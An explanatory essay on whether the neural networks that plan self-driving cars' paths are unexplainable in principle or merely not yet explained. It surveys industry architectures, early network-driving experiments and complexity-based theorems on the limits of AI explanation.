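# Whether self-driving car software is unexplainable in principle or only not yet explained

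## How self-driving software decides and what explaining it would mean

Self-driving software turns readings from cameras, and in many designs from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), into steering, braking and acceleration. Early versions consisted largely of rules and calculations that engineers wrote by hand. Since the mid-2010s, developers have used neural networks for more and more of the work. These are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting the network to examples of driving.

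Engineers can inspect every weight in a self-driving car's neural network, but they mostly cannot say, in terms that another person could check, why the network braked at one junction and drove through the next. Some people conclude that no understandable explanation exists, while others think that one exists and that researchers will find it with better tools. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the software computes and what would count as explaining it.

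### Pipelines and single networks

In a modular pipeline, engineers split the driving task into parts and pass readable data from each part to the next. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist eleven metres ahead moving at four metres a second. A prediction module estimates where each object will go. The planner then chooses the car's trajectory, which is its sequence of positions for the next few seconds, and a control module converts the trajectory into movements of the wheel and pedals. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) traces the design to the robot races that the US defence research agency DARPA held in the 2000s. Stanley, which completed a 142-mile desert course in 2005, and Boss, which won DARPA's urban race in 2007, both worked this way.

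When a pipeline car brakes for no good reason, an engineer can inspect the data passed between its modules. If the object list contains a pedestrian who was not there, the fault lies in perception. If the list is right but the trajectory is wrong, the fault lies in a later module. Modules in a modern pipeline may themselves contain neural networks, so the engineer can read what a module produced but often cannot tell how it did so.

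Passing readable data between modules has drawbacks. Engineers choose the data by judgement, and as Zablocki and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that those choices are the best for driving. Errors also pass from one module to the next. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the newsletter Understanding AI that no list of variables is enough for good driving, because "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer" (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, 2025).

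An end-to-end model removes the hand-chosen divisions between processing stages. One trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and training uses errors in that output to adjust weights all the way back to the input. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that people choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. Developers who followed this reasoning deliberately gave up some interpretability in pursuit of better driving.

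Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. A system can have several distinct modules and still be trained end-to-end, with errors propagated back through all of them.

### A learned planner, step by step

For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built an end-to-end planner small enough to follow from input to output. The planner takes one front-camera image, the car's recent motion, and a route instruction (left, right or straight).

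A vision network first divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The planner keeps a separate list of 384 numbers, the query, which at first holds only the car's recent motion and the route instruction. Four transformer blocks, the kind of component also used in chatbots, then update the query one after another. Each block brings a weighted mixture of the patch lists into the query, with weights that depend on what the query already contains. After the fourth block, the query combines the route instruction, the car's recent motion, and whatever in the picture helped to predict good driving during training.

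A small network converts the final query into a set of candidate trajectories. Each candidate is a series of pairs (v, ω), where v is speed and ω is the rate of turning, and a motion formula converts the pairs into positions on the road. In the formula's simplest form, the heading changes at each time step by ω times the step's duration, and the car moves forward along that heading by v times the same duration. Because the candidates pass through a formula of this kind, none can move the car directly sideways.

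Another small network scores the candidates. It receives one trajectory τ together with the final query Q and returns a single number, the cost s(τ, Q). With candidates τ₁ to τₙ, the planner's choice is

τ* = the τᵢ for which s(τᵢ, Q) is lowest.

Suppose the best stopping path at a junction has a cost of 0.31 and the best path straight through has a cost of 0.36. The car stops because 0.31 is lower, and the decision involves no further step. An engineer can look at the picture, read the route instruction, draw both paths on a map and compare the two costs. But the 0.05 difference comes from the 384 numbers of the query and the weights that produced and used them, and none of those numbers is labelled.

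This is a research model that uses one camera. Gagvani and colleagues trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset rich in unusual situations. They tested it open-loop, comparing its plans with recorded driving, so the plans never affected what happened next. Its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the reference path, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three rival planners. The design is therefore competitive on that test and a fair example of its type. Other learned planners output a single trajectory directly and leave no rejected alternatives to compare.

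### What the companies run in 2026

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had passed that distance. The company places its software between the two textbook designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a second, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third network, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides for an engineering conference, shows the same three networks.

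Waymo's networks pass two kinds of data between them. The first is readable and describes objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The second consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training rather than from an engineer. An engineer can read the object list to learn what the system detected, and can test that part by itself. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, so the cause of a particular manoeuvre may lie in something the object list leaves out. The checking layer has a similar limit, since its approval of a path does not show why the decoder proposed it.

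Tesla describes a purer case in its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its request for European approval of the driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised). The company says the core of the system is a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. It adds that the trajectory comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization" and is therefore incompatible with rules-based regulation. But optimisation alone doesn't make a planner hard to explain, since hand-written planners can optimise too, and an engineer can read the objective they minimise. A learned planner is harder to explain because its objective comes from training. In remarks reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, contrasted the company's single network with rivals' separate perception, planning and control. Understanding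 AI also quotes him as saying that Tesla's older modular code was "so much easier to debug", but that the company found human values very difficult to write down as code.

Wayve, a London company that supplies carmakers, launched supervised rides on Uber's London service in September 2026. Wayve (2026) describes its technology as based on end-to-end AI. Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's system also produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. In the same report, Waymo said that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" and that it still needs rules and maps alongside them.

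Several other suppliers keep more structure. NVIDIA sells a dual stack, in which a safety-certified perception and planning system sits beside an end-to-end system running its Alpamayo model. Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text, can write out reasoning, and outputs driving actions. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, favours what it calls compound AI. Its *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry* describes this as separate layers for perception, decision-making and planning, and warns that end-to-end decisions can be hard to interpret. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) uses the same name for an approach between pipelines and pure end-to-end learning.

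These companies are all describing their own products, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it differs from its competitors. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences between Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are smaller than any of the three admits, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert" subsystem. The labels do little to settle the question of explanation, because Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and NVIDIA all let a learned network propose paths, and that network needs explaining whatever else is in the system.

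### Where the worry came from

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while the computer recorded the camera picture and his responses, then let the network take over. This went well until the Humvee swerved as it approached a bridge and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. The network had no block of memory where he could look up what it had learned, so he found the fault only by showing it many different images and recording how it responded. It had been using the roadside grass to determine the road's direction, and the scene looked different at the bridge. Pomerleau recalled the episode for Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*.

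Both sides of the argument can use this story. Pomerleau found a one-sentence explanation without decoding any of the network's weights. But he found it after the swerve, by extensively testing a network he later called "a poor man's version" of modern ones. He then knew that the network relied on the grass, but not everything else it relied on.

Twenty-five years later NVIDIA repeated the experiment with a much larger network and in real traffic. Bojarski and colleagues trained the network on about 72 hours of human driving, adjusting its weights to shrink the squared difference between its steering and the human driver's. To teach it to recover from mistakes, they added images in which the car appeared off-centre or askew, each paired with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of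 the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The engineers had not specified what a road looks like, but the network's early layers learned to pick out road edges. When the engineers displayed the activity of the first two layers for a picture of an unpaved track, the outline of the track stood out clearly, while a picture of forest produced mostly noise. They could not cleanly separate the part of the network that detects things from the part that steers, and they called for better ways to visualise the steps inside the network.

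Outside NVIDIA, the car became a standard example of an inscrutable machine. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, published in July 2016 after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, quoted the roboticist Karl Iagnemma as saying that end-to-end training yields "a fairly inscrutable function". The worry became famous the following April, when the same magazine published *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017). The article opened with the NVIDIA car on the roads of Monmouth County and described its "mysterious mind". Knight wrote that the car followed no instruction from any engineer or programmer. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, quoted him: "We've never before built machines that operate in ways their creators don't understand."

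Knight argued that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) should not spread into medicine and finance unless researchers found ways to make it more understandable, which presumes that such ways might be found. Readers have often taken the article to make the stronger claim that such machines cannot be explained.

### Why reading the numbers is not enough

The NVIDIA network had about 250,000 weights. A person who spent one second on each would finish in just under three days. The car processed thirty camera frames a second, and each frame involved about 27 million connections because the network reused many weights across the picture. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about ten months to work through a single frame. They could then state the exact steering command for that frame, but they would still not know whether the network had relied on the kerb, the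 painted line or the grass.

Readers of hand-written code are rarely in this position, because programmers name things. For example, a reader can easily see the purpose of a line that compares the distance to a pedestrian with the stopping distance. Training changes whichever weights reduce the error, without naming them, and spreads what the network learns over a great many of them. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher whom Castelvecchi interviewed, compared this to the brain, where he said the first digit of a phone number is probably stored in a bunch of synapses, close to the other digits, rather than in a well-defined sequence of bits.

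The activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a given picture, are just as visible and hardly easier to read. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features, which are patterns across many units that tend to stand for one thing, such as a red light. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large set.

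Calling these networks black boxes can mislead. A company may keep its weights secret from outsiders, but its own engineers have full access to the mechanism. They still lack a translation of the mechanism into terms such as "cyclist", "right of way" or "too fast for this bend", and some assurance that the translation is correct.

### One stop at an empty junction

An invented case helps separate the things people mean by "explanation". A car with a learned planner approaches a junction on a clear afternoon. The light is green, and there are no other vehicles or pedestrians. The car stops, waits two seconds and drives on. The passenger wants to know why. Suppose a shop window reflected a red neon sign at about the height of a traffic light, and this reflection caused the planner to give stopping a better score than going.

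The car's screen displays the message "slowing because of a restricted view to the left". A van is parked on the left, and a careful human might well have slowed for it. Engineers later edit the van out of the recorded picture and run the planner again, and it still brakes. When they edit out the reflection and leave the van, the planner drives through. The message was plausible but wrong about why the car braked. A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Zablocki and colleagues warn that explanations supplied afterwards by a separate method are not guaranteed to be faithful, since their designers may choose and optimise them to persuade.

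The explanation "The car stopped because of the red reflection, and otherwise it would have gone through" is faithful in this story, but it is local, meaning that it accounts for one decision or for decisions in closely similar situations. Zablocki and colleagues cite a standard from the legal and computing scholars Doshi-Velez and Kortz, under which an explanation should do at least one of three things: identify the main factors, show whether changing a factor would have changed the outcome, or show why two similar-looking cases ended differently. This explanation does all three, since it also accounts for why the same car crossed the same junction without slowing the day before, when the sign was off. But it gives little guidance about how the car will respond to a red umbrella or a setting sun. The editing experiment showed that the decision depended on the reflection, but tracing how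 the reflection changed the cost inside the network requires examining the activations.

A complete explanation is a faithful account that reproduces the model's behaviour on every input, including scenes with umbrellas and sunsets. In one sense every network already has one, namely the file of weights plus the program that runs it. Zablocki and colleagues observe that an exhaustive description of a system's processing counts as complete even if nobody can comprehend it. The rule "the car stops at red lights and goes at green ones" is easy to understand but incomplete. It may hold at thousands of junctions, but it gives the wrong answer at this one. Many useful accounts lie between these two extremes. For example, "Red patches at traffic-light height raise the cost of going" would explain a whole family of stops but not most of the car's driving.

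### Three questions inside one

Whether self-driving software can be explained is really three questions: whether a faithful explanation that a person could understand exists, whether anyone could find it with feasible effort, and whether anyone has it now. The main positions differ on which is the first question whose answer is no.

| Position | Does it exist? | Could people find it with feasible effort? | Do people have it now? |
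|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplainable in principle | No | No | No |
| Existing but out of reach | Yes | No | No |
| Not yet extractable | Yes | Yes | No |

Self-driving software is unexplainable in principle if there is no faithful account of it that a human could understand, so that no future tool could find one. It is only not yet explained if such an account exists and people could find it, but present methods fail to. An intermediate view is that an understandable account exists, but finding or confirming it would take more resources than anyone could ever have.

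The last column is the same for all three positions, so the fact that engineers cannot explain these systems today does not support one position over another. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that Wayve's system is "difficult to peer into" to see how it makes decisions. His remark is equally consistent with all three positions, as is Iagnemma's from 2016.

The roboticist Hod Lipson imagined computers trying to explain to people what they had worked out, and told Castelvecchi that at some point "it's like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". That comes close to denying that an understandable explanation exists. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, grants that people could reasonably call end-to-end networks uninterpretable five or ten years ago, but says good tools have since changed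 this. He still thinks it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be "strictly interpretable", in the sense that someone could point to a single line of code or a single thing that caused an outcome. Kendall sells such a system, so he has an interest in saying that the tools have improved. His concession about strict interpretability gives up less than it seems to, because an explanation can name several interacting causes and still be understandable.

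Some developers would rather change the network than argue about whether an existing one has an explanation. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* already advertises "explainable" decisions based on the system's architecture. Researchers have also tried concept layers, which force the decision through units trained to match named human concepts. A person can support this approach and still give any of the three answers about the networks now on the road.

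The answer can also depend on the kind of explanation. Someone may hold that no person could ever grasp a complete explanation of a large planner and still expect a faithful local explanation of almost any single stop. Pomerleau had a local explanation in 1991, when he found that his network was using the grass beside the road to steer. Taken strictly, "unexplainable in principle" rules out even local explanations for the decisions it covers, so it is a far stronger claim than denying that a complete explanation is possible, although people often use the phrase for both.

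## The case that no complete explanation can be short enough to understand

A planner's choice can depend on millions of weights, while a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. Many people conclude that any explanation short enough to follow must leave something out, and several researchers have tried to prove it. Their theorems are about complete explanations, which reproduce a model's behaviour on every input, and they establish less about self-driving cars than about chatbots and image generators.

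### Yampolskiy's two claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) made two related claims about intelligent systems in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. The first, unexplainability, is that nobody can explain some of their decisions in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate.

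Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that approves or refuses a mortgage based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights tells the applicant nothing useful. The applicant can follow an explanation that gives only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on the two alone might have gone the other way. Yampolskiy argues that with billions of contributing factors, an exact explanation is just a copy of the network.

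The example is less decisive than it looks, because a fact can contribute to a decision without affecting its outcome. Naming two facts accurately explains why the bank refused if no realistic change to the other 98 would have reversed the refusal, but the explanation is wrong if small changes to many of them would have. Engineers can check this case by case, as they did by editing the picture of the empty junction.

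Yampolskiy also compares explanation to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the model and data behind them. He adds that an AI could limit itself to decisions it can compress, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

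The counting argument is correct, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are noise. Photographs compress well even though almost no strings do, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be alike. A planner's weights come from training on roads, which are full of regularities, so the counting argument does not show whether a particular planner can be compressed.

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation would prove the decision correct. For example, a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be too long for anyone to follow. He points out that engineers could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read without understanding.

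Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He grants that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions mean, and it fails for a planner. Anyone can repeat the network's finite arithmetic and so prove that it gave stopping a cost of 0.31. The passenger at the junction did not ask for proof that stopping was right, which may be impossible to give.

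Yampolskiy limits his claims to superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains. He says that simple programs for narrow tasks, such as tic-tac-toe players, are fully explainable, and that a spectrum lies in between. A self-driving planner belongs somewhere on that spectrum, since it performs one task and outputs only paths but must handle endlessly varied situations on city streets. Placing it more exactly requires a measure of how complicated a planner is.

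### The length of the shortest program

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is tiny. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The same measure applies to a function f, such as a planner that turns pictures into paths:

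K(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x.

A planner's complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between them, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. Every planner's complexity also has a known upper limit. For a planner with ten million 16-bit weights, the limit is about 160 million bits plus the length of the code that runs it. A shorter program that does the same thing may or may not exist.

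No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one could. A programmer could use it to write a program that searches all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some threshold, set far above the length of the program itself. The program would then print a string whose complexity means that no program that short can print it. This contradiction shows that the method cannot exist. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) distinguishes finding a short program from proving that it is the shortest.

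### Why a simpler account must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. To make this precise, Rao counts g as interpretable if K(g) is below some limit that represents human capacity. The complexity gap theorem then states:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

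Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. For the proof, suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f), which is a contradiction.

This proof is sound, and it works even without the constant. The theorem nearly restates the definition of complexity, since calling f complex already means that no short program computes it.

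A 700,000-character book holds about five million bits. If it describes a planner with a complexity of 100 million bits, then by Rao's theorem it must be wrong about at least one picture. That picture might be static that no camera on a road would ever record. The error might also be very small, because Rao's accompanying bound guarantees only that it is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the planner expresses positions as 16-bit numbers across a range of 200 metres, that difference is about three millimetres. If positions can be any real number, the guaranteed error is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a book that predicts, to within a few millimetres, every path the car will ever take.

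Rao tries to show that simplification can fail much more badly, using yes-or-no functions whose answers are set by coin tosses. According to Rao, almost any such function disagrees with every noticeably simpler explanation on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao's counting supports this only for explanations up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table of answers, but the theorem is stated for explanations almost as long as the table. Even the weaker version shows that random functions are hard to summarise even roughly. But a random function has no regularities, and a planner that drives well on streets absent from its training data must have learned some.

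Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as models become more complex, but the bound Rao cites for this depends on the spacing between possible outputs, which is unrelated to complexity. Rao has shown that a simple account of a complex model must contain some error, but not that the error must be large enough to matter.

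### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that an AI system cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable to people and completely faithful.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use length instead. They argue that an explanation must be reasonably short to be understood, though shortness alone is not enough. A person reading English day and night at a normal speed would read about four billion bits a year. A network with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion bits, or about four years of reading. They point out that long but repetitive text is no exception, because a short program can replace the repetition.

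Their central inequality is:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

For a car, its terms have the following meanings.

- x is the input, such as a camera picture together with the car's speed and route instruction.
- y is an output, such as the path that a good driver would take.
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y, given x. Its negative logarithm measures the model's surprise at y, so an output with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of three bits. Good performance means low average surprise.
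- e is the explanation of the model's behaviour on input x, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the number of bits per character, which is seven for plain ASCII text. Suzuki and Wang call e completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to recover the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Averaged over the situations the model meets, it measures the complexity of the environment.
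- c is a constant that stays the same for every model, input and output.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate how likely the model is to produce each output, and can then use a standard scheme to give likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones. The code for y is at most four bits longer than y's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under the model. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints y given x. This program must be at least C(y|x) bits long, because C(y|x) is the length of the shortest such program. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

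Therefore, if C(y|x) is large, either the surprise or the explanation must be large too. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers who want good performance in a complex environment should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

Complexity forces an explanation to grow only when the right output is predictable but takes a long program to work out. If good drivers began to vary slightly and unpredictably in when they brake, the variation would increase C(y|x). But it would increase the model's surprise by about as much, so the explanation would not need to get any longer.

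Suzuki and Wang also show that a complicated environment can have a simple, nearly perfect model. They construct an environment by slightly changing the probabilities of two outcomes, one of which takes a very long program to specify. An exact description of that environment can be as long as they like, but a short model that ignores the change performs almost as well as the best possible one. They therefore use the complexity of individual outputs rather than the complexity of the rule that generates them.

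They accept that nobody can calculate their measure for a real environment. They hypothesize that language is complex in the required sense, citing as evidence that nobody produced good text by computer before large language models. Tesla's trouble writing human values as code is similar evidence about driving. But failing to find a short program does not show that there is none.

### What the inequality requires of a planner

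Suzuki and Wang do not discuss cars, and the calculation below is not theirs. It uses assumed sizes. A path of 20 points, with two coordinates per point and 16 bits per coordinate, takes up 20 × 2 × 16 = 640 bits.

If y is the path that a human driver took, the inequality puts no limit on the explanation of a planner that always outputs a single path. The planner built by Gagvani and colleagues, for example, would almost never match the human's path exactly. It would therefore give that path a probability of zero, its surprise would be infinite, and the inequality would hold however short the explanation was. Surprise is a sensible measure of performance for a language model, which spreads probability over many possible words, but a poor one for this sort of planner.

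The inequality is more informative if y is the planner's own path. That path has zero surprise, so the explanation must account for all of C(y|x). But a program can print any path by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is at most 640 bits plus a constant. At seven bits per character, the inequality therefore requires at most about 90 characters of explanation per decision, plus a constant.

Suzuki and Wang note that their result also covers a network's internal activity if the numbers representing that activity are added to the output. Gagvani and colleagues' planner has four internal states of 384 numbers each. A vision network might supply it with 1,024 image tokens, one for each patch of the picture. If each token also has 384 numbers, and every number takes 16 bits, the upper limits rise as follows.

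| What counts as output | Size in bits | Most text the inequality can require | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path of 20 points | 640 | About 90 characters | 5 seconds |
| Four planner states | 24,576 | About 3,500 characters | 3 minutes |
| 1,024 image tokens | 6,291,456 | About 900,000 characters | 14 hours |

The reading times use Suzuki and Wang's figures of 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word. Reading a long novel's worth of text about one touch of the brakes would be tedious, but a person could do it.

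These are upper limits, and the real requirements may be far lower. If a car brakes steadily in a straight line, a program can generate its path from its speed and a single rate of deceleration. Image tokens for neighbouring patches of blue sky probably repeat much of the same information.

The constant c is negative, so it lowers the requirement further. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. For a single 640-bit path, a 27-byte interpreter is enough to cancel the whole requirement. Even if a better proof subtracted the interpreter's length only once, 80 bytes would be enough. Any program that could read an explanation in English would be much longer than that. The inequality therefore sets almost no requirement for a single short path, but it sets a substantial one for a system that generates images, because a picture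 of a million pixels at 24 bits each leaves 24 million bits to account for.

Suzuki and Wang note only that an explanation of the whole planner must be at least as long as the explanation for any one input, up to a constant, so this requirement has the same low ceiling. A defender of the theorem can raise the ceiling by treating many scenes as one input. An explanation of the whole planner must give the right path for every scene in a list of a thousand, and those paths take up 640,000 bits, or about 90,000 characters. Longer lists raise the ceiling further, until it reaches the complexity of the planner itself. At that point the inequality adds little to Rao's theorem, and the case depends on how large K(f) is.

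### Reproducing a path is not giving a reason

Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, a list of coordinates is a completely faithful explanation of what a single-path planner does with one picture. At the empty junction, that list would reproduce the stop exactly but omit the red reflection that caused it. The sentence "It stopped because of a red reflection and would otherwise have driven through" takes about 80 characters and answers the passenger's question, but nobody could recover the coordinates from it. The minimum length for explanations that reproduce the path therefore doesn't apply to explanations that give the reason.

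A short program also doesn't have to be enlightening. Suppose a chess network learned entirely by playing against itself. The rules of chess, the training code and the starting number for the random-number generator would be enough to rebuild every weight, if the computers did the arithmetic in the same order each time. The network would therefore have a low Kolmogorov complexity, but a player who read the program would not learn from it why the network had moved its bishop. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 1998 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, who distinguish the amount of information in an object from the difficulty of understanding it and propose a separate measure of that difficulty.

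Suzuki and Wang could reply that their proof needs only the opposite claim, that nobody can understand a very long explanation. This is plausible if understanding means holding the whole explanation in mind. But people often rely on documents they could never hold in mind. For example, an aircraft mechanic doesn't memorise the maintenance manual, but can find the right page and follow it. A complete explanation of a planner might also be far too long to memorise but possible to understand one page at a time.

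The comparison works only if each page can stand alone. A page on green lights would mislead readers if a page on shop windows, hundreds of pages later, contained an exception to it. How far a planner's behaviour divides into parts that rarely interfere with each other depends on the planner, and counting bits does not measure it.

### Nobody knows how far a planner can be compressed

Both theorems matter only if the planner's behaviour is very complex, and nobody can establish that for a particular planner. The size of the weight file gives an upper limit on K(f), as do any shorter program that someone finds and Rao's estimate for neural networks, which is based on the number of weights and their precision. Lower limits are much harder to obtain. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms can prove lower limits only up to a fixed size, which depends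 on the axioms. Infinitely many objects are more complex than that, but the axioms cannot prove it of any particular one.

So whether a given planner has a short description is a matter of conjecture. Even if one exists, finding it might take more effort than anyone could put in.

Rao gives one reason to expect some compression. Real data tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, since most arrangements of pixels look nothing like a street. Rao shows that, for functions that change smoothly, the length of an approximate explanation has to grow only with the number of ways real inputs vary, not with the number of pixels. In Rao's example, inputs with 1,000 dimensions might vary in only ten.

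Reducing the number of directions of variation makes an explanation far shorter, but it may still be too long to understand. An approximation that divides each direction into ten steps and stores one value for each combination would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ values for 1,000 directions and ten billion for ten directions. Ten billion values are still too many for anyone to read. But this is only one way to write the explanation, and a function with more structure could have a much shorter one.

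### Partial and local explanations

Neither theorem rules out explanations that cover only part of a planner's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang consider only completely faithful explanations and leave the limits on partly faithful ones to future work. Their recommendation to explain the parts that matter assumes that useful partial explanations exist.

Rao goes further and claims to prove that local explanations are short. The theorem covers functions whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. According to the theorem, an explanation accurate to within δ for all inputs within a distance r of a chosen one needs a length that grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. If this were true, the car's behaviour in closely similar scenes could be explained briefly no matter how complex the planner was.

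The proof works only for very small neighbourhoods. If r is no more than δ/L, the output barely changes within the neighbourhood, so a single stored value describes it throughout. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small pieces and proposes a short program that finds the piece containing a given input and returns the value for that piece. Finding the piece is easy, but to return the right value the program must either store a value for every piece or contain a copy of the model, and Rao's estimate of its length includes neither. A neighbourhood ten times as wide as a single value can describe needs about a hundred pieces if inputs vary in two directions, and about ten billion if they vary in ten.

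Rao's simpler result does hold, that for any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, because an explanation that works everywhere also works locally. This shows that local explanations are no harder than global ones, though they may still be hard.

Even where Rao's proof works, it covers the least interesting cases. A single stored value records that the car stops in this scene and every nearly identical one, but not why. The passenger wants to know what would have made the car go. Gagvani and colleagues' planner picks the path with the lowest cost, so a slight change in the picture can reverse the order of two costs and switch the car from stopping to driving through. The path jumps there, so no fixed L limits how fast it changes. A useful local explanation has to cover scenes on both sides of the jump, and neither Rao nor Suzuki and Wang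 establish how long such an explanation must be.

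## The case that an explanation may exist and still be beyond human reach

Even if a planner has an explanation short enough to read, people may never identify it. They may be unable to take in everything it depends on, or the search for it may take longer than anyone has. A search may also produce several explanations that fit equally well, with no way to choose between them. Better tools would help with some of these obstacles more than others.

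### What a person is able to know

Philosophers studied this problem in computer simulations before they studied it in neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if, given human nature, the person could never know them all, even with further study.

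Nobody could know what each of the millions of connections in NVIDIA's 2016 steering network did. Whether this makes the network essentially opaque depends on how many of the connections are relevant, which the definition leaves open. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. At the empty junction, the passenger needs to know about the red reflection, and an engineer may also want to know how it counted against going. Neither needs to know the multiplications for a patch of sky that didn't affect the decision.

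Under this definition, a process is essentially opaque if even one relevant element is beyond human reach. A planner can therefore be essentially opaque even when people have faithful explanations of many of its stops.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape and no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had those concepts when they began to simulate water, but some simulations of many interacting agents produce patterns that nobody has described before, and researchers have to invent new terms for them. The concept "cyclist" may be enough to make sense of one part of a planner's activity, while another part may need a concept that nobody has yet formed.

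Humphreys also accepts that some opacity could disappear. He writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now solve by calculation, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. A limit that looks permanent may therefore result from gaps in current mathematics.

### Numbers that match no human concept

In 2020 and 2021, Humphreys argued that deep networks have a further kind of opacity, which he called representational. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the argument is that a network constructs its own internal representations, which are implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people must work out what the numbers refer to, often without knowing how. They are distributed because many units together represent one thing, and each unit helps to represent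 many things. A traditional scientific model is easier to read because most of its variables each stand for one thing, such as a temperature.

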